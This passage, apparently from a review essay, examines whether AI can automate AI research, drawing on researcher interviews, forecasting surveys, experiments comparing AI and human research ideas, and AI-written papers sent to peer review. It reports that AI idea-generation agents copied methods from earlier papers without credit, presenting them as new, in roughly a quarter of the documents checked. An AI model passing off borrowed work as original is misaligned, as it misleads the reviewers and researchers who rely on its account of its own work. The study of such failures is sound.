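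Owen showed them examples of the tasks that evaluators were developing for AI agents. In one, the agent had to replace part of a language model with a variant that needs less compute, then retrain and test the model. In another, it had to find a bug in code that runs on GPUs. Six of the eight thought that an AI able to do such tasks would automate a substantial share of their working hours, and one of them estimated 60%. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 60% of a project's work a hundred times faster, the whole project would go about two and a half times as fast. Another researcher expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Saving three days out of sixty would make a project only about 5% faster. The same researcher said that the really hard bugs raise no error and produce mathematically wrong results.

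Their forecasts for the following five years varied just as widely. Two expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description. Two expected modest help, one of whom called a 20 to 50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. Owen attributes these differences mostly to when people thought AI would master engineering, because everyone agreed that the gains would come from engineering. The two optimists' forecast came true early. By 2026, Karpathy's agent was running hundreds of experiments in two days from written instructions.

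The interviews give mixed evidence about academic views. Researchers did say AI lacked novelty, along with reliability, long-range planning and deep reasoning. But when Owen asked about the automation of AI R&D, they talked about code rather than original insight, and they thought that automating code would speed research up a lot. One participant's example of novelty was also far from the academic kind. It was a training method that has never worked on a small model but turns out to work on a very large one, which a university group with eight GPUs would never discover.

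In Owen's interviews, researchers who described their own week in detail described mostly execution, including some who think ideas are what matters. Owen chose the eight interviewees, and some of them came from companies, so they can't represent the whole profession.

### What thousands of published authors forecast

The largest body of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers that 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. The survey indirectly tests the account because it asked about both single research tasks and the job of AI researcher. The forecast dates should be close together if respondents thought of the job as a bundle of tasks, and later for the job if they thought it contained something more.

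| What AI would do | Year by which respondents saw an even chance |
|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2028 or earlier |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | about 2035 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | about 2042 |
| Outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Outperform people in every occupation | 2116 |

Replicating a paper means executing somebody else's idea. Researching and writing a new one also requires coming up with the question and hypothesis and arguing that the result matters. The seven-year gap between the forecasts for these two tasks is the closest thing in the survey to an estimate of how much longer ideation will take to automate, though about 250 people judged each task and the two groups were not the same.

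The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) charts respondents' forecasts in two panels. The near-term panel includes fine-tuning a model, replicating a paper, and the jobs of truck driver and shop assistant. The long-range panel, marked at 2050, 2100 and 2150, includes the jobs of AI researcher and surgeon and the automation of all occupations. Respondents therefore expected AI to take over their own job well after it could fine-tune models, and after it could drive trucks.

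Respondents seem to give later dates whenever they are asked about jobs, so a later date for this job does not show that they think it takes something extra, such as insight. The date they give for AI doing every occupation is about seventy years later than the date for every task, even though an AI that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they do not know the reason.

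The questions about tasks and jobs also used different criteria. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, while a job counted as automatable only once machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. One would therefore expect a gap between the answers about the job and the tasks whether or not academics take "AI researcher" to mean "source of original ideas".

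Grace and colleagues also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), ahead of health care and management. Respondents apparently regarded work like their own as especially hard to automate. They know that work best, but people in most professions probably think their own work is especially hard to automate too.

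Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers to estimate, for each of five inputs, how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of it. Respondents gave the most weight to the falling cost of computation and the least to researcher effort and better algorithms, which suggests that they do not think AI advances mainly through original ideas. They did think all five inputs mattered, and so many answered 0% or 100% that some probably misread the question. Still, a researcher may regard new concepts as the essence of research while thinking that cheaper computation contributed more to AI's recent progress.

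#### How far to trust the dates

The headline years depend heavily on method. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them, *F*ᵢ(*t*), for the probability that respondent *i* gives to the milestone arriving by year *t*. They averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The headline year is the year when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose four people in ten think the milestone is centuries away, so their curves stay near zero. The average then reaches 50% only when the other six are, on average, 83% confident. A large minority who think the event very remote can therefore make the headline date late, even when most people expect the event decades sooner. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both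 require judgement calls.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The date by which AI had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

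About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey, for a $50 reward. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This is evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey, but it also means that many of the dates respondents gave were probably quick guesses.

Experts' forecasts for mathematics differ widely. Proving theorems is one of the four parts of the academic picture, and researchers expected it to be among the last that AI could do. Respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which is longer than they thought it would take to write a good machine learning paper. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81%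 chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

#### Newer surveys

The AI Impacts respondents were not all academics, since researchers at companies publish at the same conferences. The project ran the survey again in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, again selected by where they had published. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts' headline forecasts combine the answers of professors and company staff.

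Other surveys compare experts with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in many fields. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about the acceleration of AI R&D, which compared eight specialists in AI forecasting with ten superforecasters. The institute's own panel makes the same comparison. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the two groups mostly forecast similar progress, and that where they differ the experts tend to expect more. These surveys don't show whether professors and lab scientists would differ.

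In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast is that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2050. The definition requires an AI that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes AI research. But an AI that left people to choose the research questions could arguably meet this definition, and many academics would say that it had not automated research.

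Labs also survey their own staff, but about a different job. Chan and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic survey on whether Claude Opus 4.5 "could completely automate a junior ML researcher". A junior researcher mostly carries out other people's ideas, so lab staff who expect AI to replace one soon may not disagree with published authors who expect the job of AI researcher to last for decades.

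*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer poll, from November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. People can want this because they expect powerful AI soon or because they distrust the companies, so the poll is a poor guide to when they expect powerful AI. Field and colleagues' interviews with nine academics and eleven current or former lab researchers are still the best evidence for comparing universities with labs directly.

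### Other reasons for academic doubt

The interviewees had their own explanations for the divide, and few of these have anything to do with what counts as research.

One possible explanation for academics' doubts is that they criticise by habit. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work also told Field and colleagues that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Field and colleagues add that peer review rewards critical analysis and that AI has a long history of broken promises. This explanation is plausible, but it only accounts for why academics would doubt a bold claim, not why they would doubt AI's ideas more than its code. The academic picture of research would explain that difference, but lab researchers draw the same distinction.

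Fear of ridicule affects what people say more than what they think. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A lab researcher believed that academics worried about their funding. If fear were the main cause of academics' scepticism, they should sound less sceptical when they answer anonymously. The AI Impacts survey gives a hint of this. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked about 300 respondents to assess the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. This suggests that the field does not consider the idea crazy, although some of the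 respondents worked in industry.

Academics may also have thought less about the question. All the lab researchers in the interviews said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. The Stanford student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem, and the AI Impacts figure of 7.6% supports this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine learning researchers knew little about the central concepts of AI safety. Unfamiliarity makes forecasts less stable but doesn't in itself make them later. People with nothing else to go on may well rely on their experience of their own work, so academics would again be forecasting from the academic picture of research.

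The best-supported explanation is probably that lab staff see stronger models earlier. A former lab researcher described watching arguments against further progress turn out to be false every couple of years, and thought this first-hand experience accounted for much of the difference. The AI Impacts surveys fit this explanation. ChatGPT came out between the summer 2022 and October 2023 surveys, and respondents' predicted date for AI that outperforms people at every task became thirteen years earlier. It had become only one year earlier over the previous six years. Respondents had seen AI do much more by the end of those fourteen months, while their idea of what research is cannot have changed much. However, the four former lab researchers had also seen internal models, and their views were mixed.

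Commercial incentives could make lab researchers too optimistic, which would make academics the better judges. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors, not reviewers, and gain from exaggerating what their models can do. This is a good reason to discount company announcements but a weaker reason to discount what employees say in anonymous interviews. Still, many employees own shares and may have come to believe what their company tells investors.

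Geography might matter too, but the sources conflict. The professor at the Chinese university said that disbelief in an intelligence explosion was widespread in China, and interviewees with a European background reported similar doubts. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task eleven years earlier than other respondents did. However, many of them may since have moved to other countries, and the interviews and the survey covered different questions.

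Finally, people choose where to work, and lab interviewees said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. If so, the two groups already differed before they parted, and neither the labs nor academic culture caused the difference. The academic view of research could also affect the choice, since people who care most about new concepts have a reason to stay where reviewers reward such work. Questioning the same people before and after they moved to a lab could separate these explanations. If their forecasts became earlier only after the move, the likely cause would be access to internal models or lab culture rather than self-selection.

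## Experiments on research ideas and on judging them

Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to be worse at coming up with research ideas than at carrying them out. Several teams have tested this by asking experts to grade research ideas written by AI models. Others have tested whether models can tell good ideas from bad ones. A researcher can have one ability without the other. Someone with many ideas may waste years if they can't tell which is best, but a good judge of ideas can run a productive group with few of their own.

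### Having ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison between AI ideas and those of working researchers. They recruited 49 people who had published at a leading AI venue, mostly doctoral students, and gave each ten days to write up one idea for a new way of prompting, or instructing, a language model. Prompting projects need very little compute. The writers chose among seven topics, such as mathematics, coding and factual accuracy, and spent five and a half hours on average.

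The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. It read papers on each topic and produced 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. The agent expanded these into proposals and chose the best by comparing them in pairs over five rounds. An AI model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style, and 79 researchers graded them without knowing who had written which. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three kinds of test. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, were not significantly different.

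*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, points out that the design favoured the AI, because the agent entered the best of thousands of attempts and each person entered one. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The experiment therefore compared an AI's best ideas with people's ordinary ones. However, a lab that wanted ideas would also have a model generate many and pick the best.

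Ideas that read well often fail, so the same team paid people to carry them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, assigned 43 researchers at random to 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, with the source hidden. The researchers spent about 100 hours each. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers graded the papers blind. These are the average scores for the 43 ideas before and after anyone had tried them:

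| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that the human ideas ended up better. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea, none of the final differences was statistically significant, though with 43 projects only a large difference could have been. The final novelty scores were nearly equal. The AI ideas scored lower mostly on whether the method worked and whether reviewers found the result exciting.

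Reviewers of the proposals alone had often written that an idea would be exciting if it worked, while reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simple one or had not been compared with established methods. Six of the AI proposals had also promised studies with human raters, which the people carrying them out replaced with cheaper automatic grading, but the result was the same without those six. Part of the fall may be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas had scored 5.38 overall before the experiments, whereas the agent's top-ranked ideas in the first study had averaged 4.83, and a batch that its first reviewers happened to like would tend to score lower with new ones. That could account for about half a point of a two-point fall.

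Reviewers may also have misjudged the ideas' novelty. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts in language technology to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. Most were new proposals from the same idea-writing agent, four were proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, an early system that writes whole papers. When an expert reported a close match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier work's authors to confirm it. Those authors confirmed copying in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). In these, the method either matched an earlier paper step by step or took much of its content from two or three papers without credit. Including the cases in which no author replied raises the share to 36%.

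One of the published examples proposed to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was the weighted adjacency matrix from a 2023 paper under another name. The reviewers in the first study and the agent's own plagiarism check had both missed this.

The experts in this study knew they were looking for copying, which probably made them harsher, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered an expert's score by two or more points out of five. A bigger problem is that Gupta and Pruthi gave the experts no human proposals, so nobody knows how much copying they would have found there. People also reinvent things, and about 5% of the ICLR submissions that Schopf and Färber graded contained nothing new.

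#### The 2026 experiments

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but few later experiments have carried out AI and human ideas side by side. Several have instead tested whether AI would propose what human researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. Human papers don't match one another closely either, so the researchers used the match among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. A proposal often shared a paper's problem and motivation but rarely its method.

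*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual papers. AI-generated ideas agreed with the original paper on 24% of the points about the problem, but on only 5% of the points in each of the other categories, such as the method.

A proposal that matches nothing from 2026 could still be a good idea that people haven't reached yet. To check, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers grade 96 proposals and 96 human papers blind. On a scale of 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was only 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success, and reviewers thought the proposals with no human counterpart were least likely to work. However, they correctly guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, so the review was hardly blind, and some may have marked proposals down for that reason. Most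 of the six models were also small and cheap. The best rated, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Llama 4 Scout, whose ideas matched the human papers most often, received by far the lowest ratings, so resemblance to published work is a doubtful measure of quality.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) used stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of agents. An AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and other AI models judged the results. The judges rated 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, but thought only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not come up with. Of all the experiments, about two-thirds built on the paper, a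 quarter checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. The choice of model mattered a good deal, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied two-thirds of the non-obvious extensions and new directions.

No human judged these experiments or did the same task. A doctoral student asked to read a new paper and propose five quick experiments might well produce the same mix.

Some evidence also suggests that AI ideas are less varied than human ones. When Gupta and Pruthi compared titles on the same topics, the AI proposals were about three-quarters as spread out as the human papers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates that AI ideas in twelve scientific fields would have 21% less impact than the human papers that followed up the same work. That estimate deserves little weight because it relies on citations to neighbouring papers, which only weakly predict a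 paper's own citations (a correlation of 0.155).

### Recognising ideas

Baig, Joren and Benton tested in *TASTE* (August 2026) whether models could tell which research proposals experts prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart out of five. By their estimate, researchers who had taken no part in that person's discussion preferred the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

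With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning time both when comparing two proposals directly and when scoring them one at a time. In the direct comparison, it rose from 48% at the lowest setting. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, and models gave too much credit to a proposal for answering the question that had prompted it.

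The human figure covers only cases that at least one researcher found clear. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed just 53% of the time across all first-round scores, which were given before discussion.

AI judges did better in a larger test. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written ideas. The best of 14 AI judges reached 73% agreement with the scientists' overall preferences, on a measure called soft accuracy. The judges had particular trouble with feasibility. The higher figure probably reflects an easier task rather than better taste. Nineteen systems, some much weaker than others, wrote the ideas in this test, whereas one model wrote every proposal in TASTE, so the differences there were presumably finer.

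Kanke tested whether agents could judge their own ideas. Before any experiments ran, each agent ranked its five experiments and gave the probability that each would pass a threshold it had set. The AI judges later valued the agent's first choice most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them roughly in that order.

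The agents' forecasts were only moderately good. Kanke used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments usually passed. A fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well as the agents, so their own reading and searching apparently did not improve their forecasts.

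#### Predicting which experiments will work

Models beat chance more clearly when the question has a numerical answer. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) explains that agents can now easily propose changes to a model, but each test takes a slow training run and many changes don't help. An agent that could predict the results would save most of the compute these runs use.

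*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested whether two models could predict which of two solutions to the same machine learning task would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, while a rule that always chose the more complex solution was right 50.8% of the time. The models' accuracies are close to Fable 5's on TASTE, but they come from 18,438 pairs instead of 92, so luck cannot explain them.

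*TasteVal* (2026) measures how closely models can predict an experiment's exact score. The simplest method is to repeat the last experiment's score. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because two programmers can implement the same description slightly differently. Models have closed half of the gap between the simplest method and a perfect forecaster, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. A model built for this task may get there sooner. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained on records of past experiments predicted the outcomes of new ones better than two much larger general-purpose models, and it used far less computing time.

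A model can learn from every finished experiment, because the result is a correct answer. When the question is which safety proposal is better, the only answers to learn from are other people's opinions. So models are getting measurably better at one part of research taste, guessing which change will raise a score, but there is little sign of progress on the part that academics would call judgement.

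### What experts' ratings measure

The results on open-ended ideas can be no better than the opinions behind them. One check is how often experts agree with one another, where 50% is what tossing a coin would give. The teams calculated agreement in different ways, so only the broad order matters:

| What the experts judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety proposals, first scores | 53% | Baig and colleagues |
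| Ideas for prompting, human and AI | 56% | Si and colleagues |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 | 66% | Si and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 submissions on language models | 72% | Si and colleagues |
| AI safety proposals, clear cases after discussion | 77% | Baig and colleagues |

Experts agree more about finished papers than about bare ideas, presumably because they can see the results. In *Ideation Arena*, experts comparing ideas gave the same verdict 57% of the time, which is better than it looks because they could also declare a tie or reject both ideas. Such disagreement matters less when ranking AI systems, because individual quirks average out over many ratings. The ranking hardly changed when Chen and colleagues dropped half of the researchers at random. But someone deciding whether one idea is worth a year's work has only two or three opinions to go on, too few for the quirks to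 average out.

Experts could agree and still be wrong. In the follow-up by Si and colleagues, an idea's scores before the experiments were mostly poor predictors of its scores afterwards, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Novelty ratings can mislead because they depend partly on what the reviewer has read. The copied proposal with the resonance graph, for example, would look new to a reviewer who hadn't read the earlier paper.

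Judges can also favour an idea because it is familiar. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists to judge AI ideas derived from their own recent preprints. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists took part. They worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, not machine learning, and the team deliberately left out the server on which most machine learning papers appear. For each preprint, AI models received the puzzle and its background, but not the scientists' hypothesis, and proposed their own hypotheses. The scientists rated up to five of these.

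Scientists were more willing to adopt an idea the more it resembled their own. They rated such ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. How likely an idea was to be true mattered most to them, with a weight of 0.31 in a statistical model of their willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

These authors' apparent preference for the familiar may reflect knowledge as well as vanity. They had already tested their own hypotheses, and an idea close to one that held up is more likely to be true. The study can't separate the two explanations.

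Machine learning researchers may well weigh novelty and feasibility differently from life scientists. In the first study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Conference reviewers similarly mark papers down for lacking novelty. Bao and colleagues suggest that life scientists avoid risky ideas because failed experiments are expensive. A failed prompting experiment takes only an afternoon, so researchers who run them can more easily favor novel ideas.

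Models can learn these preferences. Ready-made AI judges did little better than chance at predicting which of two ideas a scientist would call more novel. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and it was right 69% of the time on ideas in biology. For comparison, they found that two scientific conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. This suggests that much of what experts reward follows patterns a model can learn from examples. It doesn't show that the model could recognise an idea that experts would dislike at first and value later.

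#### What this means for insight as a test

Academics who say that AI lacks original insight might mean several things. They are wrong if they mean that experts won't find AI ideas novel when they read them, because experts already found a 2024 model's ideas novel, though they were evidently mistaken about some of them. The claim that AI ideas don't hold up when someone tries them has better support. The AI ideas lost their lead when people carried them out, and reviewers' main doubt about the newer proposals was whether they would work. Even then, the AI ideas were not clearly worse than those of the doctoral students and other researchers in the comparison.

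The Stanford student in Field and colleagues' interviews was talking about ideas that change how a whole field works. The human writers in Si's study submitted what they considered middling ideas, and 49 of those are unlikely to include one that changes a field. Even if they did, reviewers who agree 56% of the time would probably not have recognised it. These experiments therefore leave the academic claim about the rarest ideas untested, but their evidence on ordinary ideas, the kind in most conference papers, gives academics much less reason for confidence.

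Poor judgement also matters less for an AI in some kinds of research than in others. A single agent in Kanke's study proposed its experiments and had them carried out for about $3 each, so it was simpler to run all five than to choose among them. A company that can afford only one very large training run has to choose a good one beforehand. With the small experiments that universities can afford, an AI can most easily make up for poor judgement by trying everything.

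## AI-written papers under peer review

Experts disagree a good deal when they judge research ideas alone, but academic machine learning relies on peer review of finished papers for career decisions. Reviewers have been recommending AI-written papers for acceptance since 2025. Few academics seem to think this has settled whether AI can do research, though an accepted paper should settle it if research is what gets published.

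### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed with researchers at several universities. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. A user names a branch of machine learning, and the system does the rest of the work using a few commercial language models.

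The system first has a model propose a batch of ideas, each with a hypothesis, a reason to care about it and a plan for testing it. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops any idea too close to earlier work. In one version, the designers instructed the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper, so they more or less took the academic picture of research as their specification.

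Next the system writes code. An early version modified a program that people supplied, but the later one starts from scratch. If the program crashes, the system saves the error message and tries to fix it. If it runs, another model inspects the graphs and sends back any that are misleading or lack labels. The system works on several versions of the program at once, repairing some and improving others, so its attempts form a branching tree.

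The experiments have four stages. The system gets a simple prototype working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. After each stage, a model picks the most promising version to continue. To write the paper, a model fills in a conference template section by section from the system's notes and searches the literature for papers to cite. The whole process takes from several hours to more than fifteen hours.

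The last step is *automated review*. A program writes five reviews under NeurIPS guidelines, and a model playing the senior researcher combines them into a decision. On a measure that gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, the program's decisions matched ICLR's 69% of the time, compared with 66% for two human committees at NeurIPS. Unlike the human committees, though, the program errs toward acceptance. It accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while a human committee accepted only 17% of those that another committee had rejected, so the program's acceptance is weak evidence that a paper would pass human review.

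### Three manuscripts at a workshop

Sakana's team also wanted human reviewers, so it chose a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, at ICLR 2025. The workshop was for deep learning ideas that turned out disappointing, and it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The organisers and ICLR's leaders agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

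The team submitted three manuscripts, two of which did not meet the bar for acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* that the organisers could in theory have overruled the reviewers. The team then withdrew the paper, as it had decided to do beforehand, because the field had no agreed standards for publishing such work.

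The paper tested whether a network that reads a sequence step by step would get better at combining familiar parts in new ways if training discouraged abrupt changes between steps. The method did not help on synthetic arithmetic problems, a result that fit the workshop's focus on failures. The reviewers liked the careful negative result and asked why one would expect the method to work. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data. The paper also credited a well-known network design to a textbook. The reviewers had not asked for either fault to be fixed. The team considered the paper borderline for a workshop and none of the three AI-written papers good enough for the main conference.

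*Nature* published the team's account of the system in March 2026. People wrote that article, so its acceptance shows that the referees thought the system important, but it is not further evidence of the quality of what the system writes. Jeff Clune, who led the work, told *Scientific American*, "We're saying the AI gets to be the scientist." The magazine also reported the verdict that the workshop paper was mediocre.

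### A paper at a main conference

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, soon passed a more selective review when ACL, the leading conference on language technology, accepted its paper for the main programme in 2025. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2%. According to Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, people supplied only the general subject, a weakness in the safety training of language models, and Zochi chose the angle, devised the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

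Once the draft existed, people also made the figures, corrected the formatting, checked all the results and code over several rounds, and wrote the replies to reviewers. Checking the code would have exposed the overlapping test problems in Sakana's paper. Jung and colleagues' figures for borderline ICLR papers suggest that the replies may have mattered too.

This division of labour doesn't fit well with the view that insight is the last thing AI will supply. Zochi contributed the idea and most of the execution, while people made sure it was true and defended it. Similarly, a human team later published an idea very close to another of the AI Scientist's ideas in a physics journal, to some acclaim. Yamada and colleagues say the human team executed it better.

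### What one acceptance is worth

Sakana's three manuscripts came out of 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 drafts. At each stage people chose what went forward, checking that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code did what the paper described and that the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filter the system would have written the same three papers, along with many worse ones. But somebody would still have had to find the three, which takes some of the research taste that they think the system lacks. Even after the filtering, one acceptance in three is a modest result, since a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions would be expected to accept about two of three average ones.

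Most demonstrations reveal less than this. Intology submitted a single paper because it considered that one good enough, and does not say how many others Zochi wrote. Human researchers also leave out their failures, and nobody rejects a professor's best paper because of them. But failures matter when judging whether AI can replace a researcher, because a lab would have to pay for them and sort through them.

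One way to avoid selective reporting is to release every paper, as Fujimura (2026) did in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* with all five papers from an agent that chose its own questions and ran its experiments on a laptop. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. However, Fujimura had settled on the system's design over 13 earlier runs, and found that changes to the one or two sentences setting the research area were associated with large changes in the questions' topics.

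Acceptance would be a noisy signal even if AI companies reported every failure. In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, measured this noise by giving 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them. Since each accepted fewer than a quarter of the submissions, each rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, that figure would have been about 77%. Cortes and Lawrence later found that, among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with how often the papers were later cited.

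The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with about a tenth of its submissions and got similar results. According to Yamada and colleagues, one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 17% of those that the other rejected. Many of that 17% would be near misses, and a very weak paper would have a lower chance of acceptance. Reviewers seem to recognise bad papers more reliably than they pick out the best ones. Acceptance is therefore fairly good evidence that a paper isn't terrible, but weak evidence that it contains anything important, whoever wrote it.

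### Papers by the hundred, graded by machine

One or two papers are too few to judge a system by, and human reviewers can't read hundreds, so companies have turned to AI reviewers. In February 2026 the Shanghai company Analemma streamed a run of its research system, FARS, which wrote 100 short papers in 228 hours. Zheng Zhang, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, describes the run in the essay *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (Huxiu, 2026). The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that grades papers on ICLR's scale, gave the papers an average of 5.05. The average submission to ICLR 2026 scored 4.21 and the average accepted paper 5.39, so FARS appeared to beat most human authors.

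In that comparison, the program probably graded FARS while human reviewers graded the submissions. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also ran the program on human papers, 100 that ICLR 2025 had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. They also tested 117 papers produced in their ResearchArena, where three ordinary coding agents with short written guidelines each took on 13 computer science topics three times. Zhang and colleagues read the program's reviews and decided whether each amounted to an acceptance.

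| Papers | Average score | Share that the program would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 41% |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 5% |

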